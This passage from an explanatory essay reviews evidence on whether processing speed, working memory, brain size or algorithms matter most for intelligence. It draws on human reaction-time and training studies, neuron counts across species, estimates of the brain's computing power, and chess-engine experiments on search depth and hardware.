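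People's slowest responses also predict their intelligence better than their average or fastest ones. Schubert (2019) confirmed this across 19 studies and nearly 3,800 people in *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule*. If the brain had something like a computer's clock, which sets the pace of every operation, a slow clock should affect a person's fastest responses as much as their slowest. Occasional lapses of attention would explain the pattern better.

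### Does thinking slow down with age?

In 1996 the psychologist Timothy Salthouse proposed that slower processing is a major reason why reasoning and memory decline with age. He suggested that a slow person may run out of time before reaching the later steps of a task, or may lose the results of early steps before using them in later ones. The second explanation is close to Jensen's idea. As evidence, Salthouse showed that much of the difference between older and younger people on other tests disappeared when he adjusted statistically for speed.

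However, a long reaction time can have several causes. The *diffusion model*, a mathematical account of simple decisions, separates them. In the model, a person collects noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. The *drift rate* is the average speed at which evidence builds towards the right answer. The distance between the thresholds represents caution, since a careful person waits for more evidence. *Non-decision time* is the time taken to see the stimulus and move the hand. Researchers estimate all three quantities from a person's errors and the full spread of their response times.

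In *Mental speed is high until age 60*, von Krause and Radev (2022) applied the model to data from 1,185,882 people aged 10 to 80, who had sorted words and pictures into categories as fast as they could in an online test. Average response times were shortest at about 20 and lengthened by around six milliseconds a year until the early sixties. But the drift rate, the study's measure of mental speed, rose until about 30 and stayed roughly level until 60. The slowing before 60 came from greater caution and longer non-decision times.

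In the model, caution alone can noticeably affect how long a decision takes. With the sample's average values for the harder half of the test, a decision takes about 0.55 seconds. A person who was 10 per cent more cautious but had the same drift rate would take about 0.07 seconds longer.

Scores on reasoning tests usually begin to fall well before 60, so on these figures a loss of mental speed can't explain the early part of the decline. This conclusion is uncertain because von Krause and Radev used a single task and compared different people at each age instead of following the same people over time. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence*, which used a wider range of tasks, found that drift rates rose until about 30, then fell steadily until about 60.

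The drift rate may not measure speed. Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, used a different model, in which evidence for each answer builds up separately and the person gives the answer whose total reaches its threshold first. They treated the average of the two rates as speed and the difference between them as efficiency. By these measures, someone who gathers 4 units of evidence a second for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one is faster than someone who gathers 3 and 1, but equally efficient, because the right answer gains on the wrong one at the same rate in both people.

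They fitted the model to about 1,000 young adults and 9,000 children who had to say whether each picture matched the one shown two places earlier. Efficiency accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in overall cognitive scores, and speed for less than 1 per cent. Part of the 20 per cent may reflect memory, because the task requires people to keep the last two pictures in mind. In an easier version that needed less memory, efficiency accounted for 5 per cent in the adults and 15 per cent in the children, but speed still accounted for almost nothing. Speed is the closer equivalent of a computer's operations per second, while efficiency is more like the share of those operations that are relevant to the task.

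### An experiment with nicotine

To find out whether speed causes intelligence, researchers need to make people faster and see whether they score higher. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tried this with nicotine absorbed through the skin. They tested 47 people both with nicotine and with a placebo, in a double-blind design.

The participants memorised short lists and were then timed as they judged whether a particular item had been on the list. Nicotine shortened their reaction times and brought forward the P3, a brain wave that appears roughly a third of a second after a person sees something important. Their scores on intelligence tests did not change significantly. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the result contradicts theories that greater speed causes greater intelligence. They suggested instead that some structural property of the brain affects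 both.

This was the right kind of experiment, but the result is weaker than the title suggests. *Faster equals smarter?*, an earlier conference abstract of the study, reports an estimated effect size of 0.05 for intelligence scores, compared with 0.08 for reaction times and 0.12 for the P3. If nicotine had no effect on intelligence, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when that figure is below 5 per cent, so the effect on intelligence was not quite significant.

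A trial of this size could also easily miss the effect that Jensen's theory predicts. Suppose nicotine raised people's speed by 0.3 standard deviations, and speed fully explained its correlation of 0.4 with IQ. IQ would then rise by 0.3 × 0.4 × 15, or 1.8 points, which would be hard to detect with 47 people. The experiment is evidence against a large effect of speed, but it can't rule out one of the size that the correlations imply.

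In a University of Copenhagen study reported by ScienceNordic, people on nicotine responded faster but less accurately. If nicotine caused both changes, they could partly cancel out in a test score.

### Working memory and reasoning

Working memory correlates much more strongly with intelligence than speed does. In 1990 Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal published *Reasoning Ability Is (Little More Than) Working-Memory Capacity?!* They gave four groups of people 15 reasoning tests and six working-memory tasks. One memory task was to find the value of each letter in a chain of equations such as A = B/2, B = C − 4 and C = 8. After adjusting for the unreliability of individual tests, they found a correlation of between 0.80 and 0.90 between working memory and reasoning in every group.

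*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews the later research. One meta-analysis of 86 samples found an average correlation of 0.48 between working memory and intelligence, but critics who reanalysed its data with what they considered better methods put the figure at 0.85. A separate meta-analysis, which used only studies that adjusted for measurement error, found 0.72. Hagemann and colleagues add that Kyllonen and Christal used arithmetic in both sets of tests, so people who were good at it would have done well on both, whatever their working memory capacity.

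Even a perfect measure of the correlation would not show what mechanism produces it. In 1990, Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell analysed how people solve Raven's matrices and wrote two programs to imitate them. The first solved 23 of 34 problems, performing about as well as a typical college student. The second solved 32, performing like the best students. It differed from the first in that it could find more abstract rules and had a procedure for keeping track of its goals when a problem involved several rules at once. People use working memory to keep track of goals, but the program did this better because it was better organised, without needing a bigger memory store.

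Hagemann and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they tried to use up part of people's working memory during an intelligence test. Sixty students solved Raven's matrices to the beat of a metronome. A quarter had to say a random digit on every beat, which is demanding because they must keep avoiding patterns. Others counted repeatedly from one to four or pressed four keys in order, and the rest did nothing extra. Only saying random digits lowered scores, and this condition accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in them.

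In a second experiment, 60 other students did the same extra tasks while taking working-memory tests. This time the extra tasks accounted for 40 per cent of the variation. If working memory and fluid intelligence were the same, the extra load should have harmed both about equally, so Hagemann and colleagues concluded that intelligence must depend on more than working memory.

This is better evidence of cause than any correlation, because the extra load was assigned at random. But the 15 per cent compares the harm from one particular distraction with the ordinary differences among some German university students, so it is not the share of intelligence that comes from working memory. A harder distraction or a more varied group would have given another number. Saying random digits takes up both attention and storage, so the experiment can't show which of the two the students were short of.

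### Attempts to train working memory

If working memory limits intelligence, enlarging it should raise test scores. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that they had raised scores by training people's working memory with an exercise called the dual n-back. A person sees a series of positions on a screen while hearing a series of letters, and signals whenever the current position or letter matches the one *n* places earlier. The program raises *n* as the person improves. The participants practised for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days. They gained more on tests of fluid intelligence than people who had not trained, and those who trained for more days gained more.

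The trial's control groups did nothing between the two tests, so the trained groups may have gained only because they expected to improve or tried harder. David Moody noted that most participants had ten minutes for a test that normally allows 45, which made it more a test of speed on the easier problems.

Two more careful trials found no such gain. Weng-Tink Chooi and Lee Thompson gave some control participants an n-back task that never became harder. Their trained groups improved by 34 per cent on the exercise after 8 days and 44 per cent after 20, but did not improve on Raven's matrices. Thomas Redick and colleagues gave their active control group a visual search task and used eight tests of fluid intelligence. People who had trained their working memory scored slightly lower than before on six of the eight.

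A third trial, *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, compared n-back training with practice at tracking moving objects. Both groups were still better at their own exercise six months later, and neither improved at anything else. In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, a six-week trial with adults aged 18 to 40, scores on several intelligence tests rose as much in people who had done no training as in those who had trained. People do better on a test after taking it once, so a gain without a control group is weak evidence that the training worked.

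In 2016 Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme combined 87 studies of working-memory training. Trained people improved by about 0.8 standard deviations more than people who had practised something else on tasks very similar to the ones used in training. The difference was about 0.3 standard deviations on other working-memory tasks and less than 0.1 on tests of reasoning, language and arithmetic.

A year earlier, however, Jacky Au and colleagues had pooled 20 n-back studies and found a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation in fluid intelligence. *Improving fluid intelligence of children through working memory training* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) also reported an improvement among 20 children aged 9 to 11. But the other 20 children in the study received no training of any kind, the same weakness as in Jaeggi's trial.

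The trials show that a few weeks of these exercises do little or nothing for intelligence. They are weaker evidence on whether working memory limits intelligence, because the exercises may not have increased working memory capacity. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* raises the possibility that people learn strategies that help only with certain tasks. A better strategy for matching letters would raise scores on the exercise without increasing capacity.

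### The patient H.M.

Brain damage can destroy one kind of memory while leaving working memory intact. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from Henry Molaison (known in the literature as H.M.), a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. For the rest of his life, Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. When the psychologist Brenda Milner examined him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953.

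His IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, probably because he had fewer seizures. He still had his vocabulary and other knowledge from earlier life, and could repeat about six digits, which is near normal. He could also learn some physical skills. Over three days he became good at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though each day he didn't remember having done it before.

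The case of H.M. shows that a person can reason at a normal level without storing new long-term memories. He scored normally on IQ tests partly because each problem contains everything needed to solve it and takes a few minutes at most, so forgetting it immediately afterwards loses no marks. But he could not live independently. Language models that cannot form lasting memories similarly do better on short problems than on long projects.

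He had also had 27 years to learn before he lost this ability, so his case cannot show whether intelligence would develop without it. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged at birth or in childhood. They couldn't reliably remember what had happened during the day, but they attended ordinary schools and learned to speak, read and write. Their factual knowledge was in the low average to average range, so they could evidently still build up knowledge gradually by some means.

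### Chess positions and strings of digits

Prior learning can change how much a person can hold in working memory. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner, and asked them to rebuild each position on an empty board. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others.

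If the master had simply had a larger memory, it would have helped with the random boards too. Chase and Simon noticed that players put down pieces in bursts with pauses in between, and that the pieces in a burst usually belonged together, for example as a group of pawns or an attack. They concluded that the master remembered about as many items as anyone else, but that each item was a familiar group, or *chunk*. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns.

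With only three players, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled more than a dozen similar studies and found that stronger players recall random boards slightly better, perhaps because some familiar patterns occur by chance. Their advantage on real positions was still much larger. The original experiment also tested only recall, so it doesn't establish that chunks make a master choose better moves.

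Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon (1980) studied how an undergraduate, S.F., developed a chunking method. His memory and intelligence were average for a student. For about an hour a day, three to five days a week, he listened to random digits at one per second and tried to repeat them. The next string was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. Over about 20 months and more than 230 hours of practice, his span rose from 7 digits to 79.

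S.F. was a keen runner and coded groups of three or four digits as race times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group made no sense as a time, he often treated it as someone's age. He then combined the groups into larger ones so that he could recall them in order. After a session he could still recall most of the digits he had heard that day, so he had stored them in long-term memory.

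His working memory itself doesn't seem to have grown. He never put more than about four digits in one group, and when the researchers switched from digits to letters, his span fell back to about six. The method depends on forming new long-term memories, which H.M. had great difficulty doing. David Drachman and Jacob Arbit reported in 1966 that H.M. couldn't learn a string one digit longer than his span, even after 25 repetitions.

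S.F.'s case also shows that a correlation across people can be a very poor guide to what happens when one person changes. If digit span correlates with IQ at 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 1.5 digits, a gain of 72 digits would predict a gain of 360 IQ points. But digit span predicts intelligence among people who do the task in the ordinary way, and S.F. had found another way to do it.

S.F. was a single volunteer, so his results can't show how many people could do the same. He might have had an unusual talent, although Chase and Ericsson later taught the system to a second runner, who eventually passed 100 digits. To improve, S.F. needed both his stored knowledge of race times and a new procedure for using it, and the improvement was confined to one task.

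### What carries over to machines

As McCarthy's contrast between people and programs implies, a correlation among people can't show how important a trait is if they all share it. As far as anyone knows, healthy people learn in much the same way. A program might lack that way of learning entirely, and no study of reaction times or digit spans would show this.

The differences in speed between people are also small. Among Der and Deary's 30-year-olds, the average response time with four choices was 539 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 72. If the times followed a bell curve, about 95 per cent of them would fall between roughly 395 and 683 milliseconds, so the slowest in that range would be only about 1.7 times as long as the fastest. A correlation measured over such a narrow range gives no guide to what happens over the factor of a million that Moravec was arguing about.

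Experiments that change something within a person are more useful for comparison with machines, because they hold the rest of the brain roughly constant. Practice changed S.F.'s method and knowledge, and his digit span rose more than tenfold. No experiment has changed a person's mental speed or working-memory capacity by nearly that much, so studies of people cannot establish whether speed, memory or algorithms would help most if each improved by the same factor.

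## Brains compared with one another and with computers

Most healthy adults of the same age differ in response speed by less than a factor of two, but brains vary far more in size across species. An African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a person's, and a raven's is about a hundredth as large. If intelligence depended mainly on the amount of hardware, people and species with larger brains should be more intelligent.

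### Brain volume and test scores

Early researchers had to measure heads from the outside. Since the late 1980s, researchers have used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to measure the brain itself. The first MRI study, in 1991, had only 40 participants. Brain volume correlated with IQ at 0.51 among the 20 men and 0.33 among the 20 women.

Larger studies found a weaker link between brain volume and IQ. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 120 samples and estimated the correlation at 0.24. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with more than 26,000 people in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (2022) and got 0.24 again. At that strength, brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in IQ. Someone whose brain is larger than 84 per cent of people's would, on average, score less than four points above the mean.

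The estimate depends on which studies researchers include and how they combine them. Pietschnig and colleagues tried 432 reasonable combinations of these choices, and the resulting correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. Three-quarters of them were no higher than 0.26.

Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* by using one large sample and registering their analysis in advance. Among 13,608 British adults, they found a correlation of 0.19 after allowing for height, age, sex and social background. Their intelligence test was very short, which tends to weaken a correlation. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combined four tests into a better measure and found a correlation of 0.28 in 18,426 people from the same national project.

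People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, but size may not be the cause. Men have noticeably larger brains than women on average, yet the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections make up for the difference in size.

### Counting neurons across species

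Volume is an even poorer guide across species, because some animals pack their neurons much more densely than others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a method for counting neurons that turns brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei. Researchers stain the nuclei that came from neurons, count them in a few small samples, and multiply to estimate the total.

The human brain has, on average, roughly 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion of these are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that supports perception, language and planning. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies that found average cortical counts of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. In each study, some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others.

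Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total. But 251 billion were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Only about 6 billion were in the rest of the brain, including the cortex. The researchers suggest that the huge cerebellum may be related to the elephant's specialised senses and movements, perhaps including control of the trunk.

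Elephants have more neurons than people in total but far fewer in the cortex, so the cortical count may be a better guide to intelligence. However, a 2014 study estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human average. Either those neurons contribute less to intelligence than human ones do, or people have underestimated how intelligent pilot whales are.

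In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues applied the same counting method to parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows and ravens. *Bird brains* explains that these birds had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar mass, and a larger share of them were in the forebrain. Some parrots and crows have as many forebrain neurons as monkeys with much larger brains.

This only partly explains why such small brains can support clever behaviour. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, ravens did about as well as great apes on tests designed for primates. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex, whereas a chimpanzee's cortex has around 7 billion. Either the tests were too easy to reveal what the extra neurons do, or ravens get more out of each neuron.

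Neurons may not be equivalent units in different animals, because they are connected differently. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds would need more neurons than mammals to perform the same computation, because they lack pyramidal neurons, the cells whose long fibres link distant parts of a mammal's cortex. However, a bird's neurons are small and close together, so signals travel shorter distances. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

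Neuron counts are more informative among animals whose brains share a basic plan. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, a survey of birds found that species with more neurons in the pallium innovate more, for example by finding new ways to feed. More hardware seems to help when the organisation stays roughly the same. Elephants, ravens and people differ in brain organisation as well as neuron count, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of hardware.

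### Slow neurons and ten bits a second

Most neurons fire no more than a few hundred times a second, and neurons in the cortex average only a few times a second. A computer chip goes through more than a billion cycles a second. Yet a person can recognise a face in under half a second.

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued that the slowness of neurons limits which algorithms the brain can use. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so the brain can take only about a hundred successive steps in half a second. To recognise a face in that time, it must use a short procedure with an enormous number of neurons working at each step. The primary visual cortex, for instance, has about 10,000 modules of roughly 100,000 neurons each, and every module analyses its own small patch of the scene.

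Parallel work can make up for slow parts only when a task divides into pieces that don't have to wait for one another, as finding edges in a picture does. People are very slow at long division, where each step needs the result of the one before.

People are slow at other deliberate tasks too. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour has a throughput of about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. At Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character of English, that is about 10 bits a second.

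Finger speed doesn't seem to be the limit. In a contest to solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, the record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. Other activities gave similar results:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
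| Playing Tetris at the top level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The senses take in far more information than the 10 or so bits a second that, by Zheng and Meister's estimate, a person uses. Each of the six million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister therefore put the ratio of sensory input to what people use at about 100 million to one. They estimate that even a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, the same rate as the whole person.

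Zheng and Meister argue that a shortage of neurons can't explain this. A realistic simulation of simple decision-making needed just 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Yet people who face two tasks at once have to delay one of them, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest that this may be a legacy of early animals, whose brains only had to choose one direction to move in. They also suggest that the brain may need billions of neurons to switch rapidly between small tasks, such as checking a car's mirrors and then its speedometer. But they have no firm explanation, and Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that there was "no useful theory" of why the prefrontal cortex needs about a billion neurons.

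If they are right, deliberate thought is slow because of how the brain is organised, and having more or faster neurons might not help much. But the figure measures only the brain's output, and a small output can take a lot of work. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing among 32 equally plausible moves produces five bits, or about 0.03 bits a second, and may have thought much harder than the typist. Similarly, the answer to a 3-SAT problem is a single bit, however long the computation takes. A low bit rate therefore doesn't show that most of the brain's capacity is idle.

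Other critics, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, in a reply described by Xie and Alanwar (2026) in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. Walking over rough ground requires constant adjustments to many muscles, and they say this kind of control engages most of the neurons in the nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including it in the figure would give a "vastly higher bit rate", although he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing.

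This objection narrows the claim but does not refute it. Brains process a lot of information in perception and movement, where they can work in parallel, but very little in step-by-step reasoning. Computers were good at step-by-step calculation decades before they could interpret images or control walking robots well.

### Estimates of the brain's computing power

In 1998 Moravec replaced his 1976 vision estimate with a simpler calculation based on the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. He assumed that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second.

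The last step is the weakest because it assumes that all brain tissue does as much computing for its size as the retina. By the same reasoning, an elephant's brain would need three times as much computing power as a person's.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating the answer. He measured computing power in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The method he trusted most is based on the number of signals that pass between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second to match the brain.

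A second method, like Moravec's, starts with a part of the brain that existing programs can roughly imitate, such as the retina or visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight, partly because nobody knows everything those parts do.

His third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith also mentioned a fourth method, based on how much information moves around the brain, but did not examine it closely.

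He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second was probably enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10 per cent. Moravec's figure falls within the first method's range, though the two estimates use slightly different units.

### What follows if the hardware is already fast enough

A supercomputer first reached 10^15 FLOP per second in 2008. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, reaches about the same speed with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, is more than twice as fast. At the top of Carlsmith's main range, matching the brain would take about 100 H100s, far fewer than a large data centre contains.

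If his central estimate is right, some laboratories have had a fast enough machine since 2008. No program run on the 2008 machine came close to human abilities, so something other than operations per second must have been missing. McCarthy made the same argument when computers were much slower.

However, that argument covers only running a finished program, and finding one may take far more compute. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A 2008 machine that could run a human-level program might have been much too slow to produce one by training.

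At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in its first twenty years. OpenAI used about half as many, 3 × 10^23, to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and the result was far less capable than a twenty-year-old at most things. On these figures, people have a better learning algorithm, have better data, or inherit a great deal from evolution. But at the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain would have performed 200 times as many operations as GPT-3's training used, and the gap in ability would be less surprising.

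All these estimates describe how much computing would be enough to do tasks roughly the way the brain does them. A better algorithm might need much less. If someone takes ten seconds to multiply 47 by 86 in their head, their brain performs 10^16 operations in that time, by the central estimate, while a computer can do the same multiplication in one operation.

The estimates also assume that the computer has all the memory it needs and can reach it quickly. Carlsmith warns that memory is often the real obstacle. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he could not store the strengths of its connections, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes. His program instead recomputed the connections at every time step, which took more compute but less memory.

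Estimates of how much the brain stores vary even more than estimates of its speed. Zheng and Meister multiply 10^14 synapses by about five bits each to get an upper limit of roughly 50 terabytes. They think people need only about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth as much. That is enough to store all the information in the genome plus 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years.

The lower figure depends on the assumption that people learn almost nothing from what they see without noticing. Zheng and Meister defend this assumption with the example of kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted, but learning that edges fall within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180 takes only about two bits. Xie and Alanwar report an estimate of raw visual input by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15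 bytes through the eyes, some 200,000 times Zheng and Meister's total for a lifetime. Much of this input is repetitive, and nobody has measured how much of it changes the brain permanently.

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold everything a person knows if the estimate of 5 gigabytes is right. Storing 50 terabytes would take more than 600 chips, even though one might be fast enough.

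## Chess and other games as tests of speed, stored knowledge and program

Games come closer to controlled experiments than comparisons between brains do. A researcher can run the same chess program on a faster machine, run a different program on the same machine, or add a table of stored positions without changing anything else. Strength is also easy to measure using Elo ratings, because the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a match. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent, and one rated 200 points above should score about 76 per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

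Most chess programs follow a design that Claude Shannon described in 1949. The program generates every legal move, then every reply to each of them, and so on to a certain depth, measured in *plies* (one ply is one move by one player). An *evaluation function* gives each position at the end of this tree a score, usually in pawns ahead or behind. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move, and plays the move that leads to the highest score. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so each extra ply makes the tree about 30 times larger.

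Better algorithms reduced this work long before the experiments described below. *Alpha-beta pruning* stops examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. This roughly doubles the depth a program can reach if it examines good moves first (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*). *Quiescence search* follows captures beyond the normal depth, so that the program does not count a queen as safe when the opponent is about to take it. In an early measurement, this was worth four extra plies. Quiescence search multiplies the number of positions by two to four, whereas four ordinary plies can multiply it by a thousand.

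### What a deeper search is worth

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a machine with special chess circuits that was the world computer champion in the early 1980s. To isolate the effect of speed, he played Belle against a copy that was identical except that it searched one ply deeper. In the first experiment, with 100 games at depths of three to eight plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 Elo points. In the second, with 300 games at four to nine plies, the gain was 217. Each extra ply takes roughly six times as much computing, so 246 points a ply is about 95 points for each doubling of speed.

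In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (2000), Heinz objected that each pair of versions of Belle had played only 20 games, and calculated that a reliable comparison needed at least 1,000. He ran 14,650 games between copies of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program.

| Depths compared (plies) | Score of the deeper copy | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 and 6 | 72.5% | 169 |
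| 8 and 7 | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 and 8 | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 and 9 | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 and 10 | 64.1% | 101 |
| 12 and 11 | 61.9% | 84 |

By the last comparison, the gain had fallen to about 32 points per doubling. According to *the new chess world champion* (2014), a post on a computer-science blog, the computer-chess community had once expected 50 points from each doubling of speed but by then expected about 30.

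Part of the decline may come from chess itself, because play cannot improve beyond perfection and strong players draw more often against each other. In Heinz's matches the share of draws rose from 31 to 52 per cent, while the copy that searched deeper kept losing about 11 per cent of the games. But even with Thompson's steady gains per ply, each equal step in strength required another sixfold increase in speed.

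### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, is the best-known success of fast hardware in AI. It had 480 custom chips, and each generated moves, evaluated positions and controlled its own part of the search. A chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu, who designed it, estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions for each position. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) put the machine's typical speed in quiet positions at nearly 200 million positions a second. It averaged 126 million during the match. In three minutes it could search all lines to about 12 plies, and it followed forcing sequences, such as a series of checks, to about 40.

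An earlier version with 216 chips had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips and made each one somewhat faster. But they thought the search was already good enough, and spent "the vast majority" of their time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. One feature dealt with rooks, which normally lose influence when one of their own pawns stands in front of them. Deep Blue gave the rook partial credit if that pawn might soon capture something and leave the file, and this feature proved critical in the second game of the rematch.

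Hsu, too, put chess knowledge ahead of speed when he revised Deep Blue's chip after the 1996 match against Kasparov. He wrote that "computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice". The match was level after four games, but Kasparov then found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily.

Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½. The change from the 1996 score corresponds to about 180 Elo points, of which the extra speed might explain 50 to 100. Twelve games are far too few to measure such a difference, so this estimate is very loose. The team changed the hardware and the evaluation together, so the matches cannot show how much each contributed.

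### New programs on old machines

Isolating the program's contribution requires running a modern program at the speed of an old computer. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, did this with Stockfish 8, one of the best chess programs of the late 2010s, by limiting the number of positions it could examine. He found that on a 100-megahertz 486, an ordinary PC chip from 1994, Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov's rating of about 2,850.

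That chip executed about 70 million instructions a second. By Hsu's conversion, Deep Blue executed the equivalent of about 8 trillion, more than 100,000 times as many. This comparison slightly overstates the newer program's advantage, because Hsu's 40,000 instructions per position was an upper figure and Deep Blue did not use its hardware very efficiently. Hippke instead compared Stockfish with older PC programs and estimated that better algorithms gave a 100- to 1,000-fold gain. He left Stockfish with more memory than a 486 would have had, but later found that extra working memory adds only a few Elo points.

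Stockfish 8 would have been hard to write in 1994, however. Its developers test small changes by playing the old and new versions against each other thousands of times, and they keep the changes that win. Those tests would have taken far too long on a 486. Faster computers therefore helped developers create the program, even though it could have run on slower ones. Moravec made this more modest argument for raw power in 1976.

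Modern programs might also do better partly because programmers designed them for big machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano proposed testing this by running old and new programs on both old and new hardware. Hippke (2021) took up the idea in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, using versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one, while good desktop processors had become only eight times faster over the same period. Running the 2013 version eight times faster narrowed the gap by 189 points, which was 50 per cent of the gap on an independent rating list and 30 per cent in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less.

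Over a longer period, the program appeared to account for more of the progress. Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, gained 274 points when Hippke ran it about 200 times faster. The gap between Rebel on its original hardware and a modern Stockfish on a modern machine was 1,215 points, so hardware accounted for 23 per cent of it by this measure. But Rebel gained about 36 points per doubling of speed, while Stockfish 8 gained about 52 per doubling between the 486 and a modern PC. If newer programs make better use of extra speed, hardware's share depends on the program used to measure it, and there is no single correct split.

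Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at historical ratings instead. Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and she attributed roughly half of this to hardware. She came to a similar conclusion for the board game Go. She called the chess estimates "very noisy". For example, in 2008 a Swedish rating list moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, at about the same time as a much stronger version of the program Rybka reached the top of the list, so the jump in the best rating reflects both changes.

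### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

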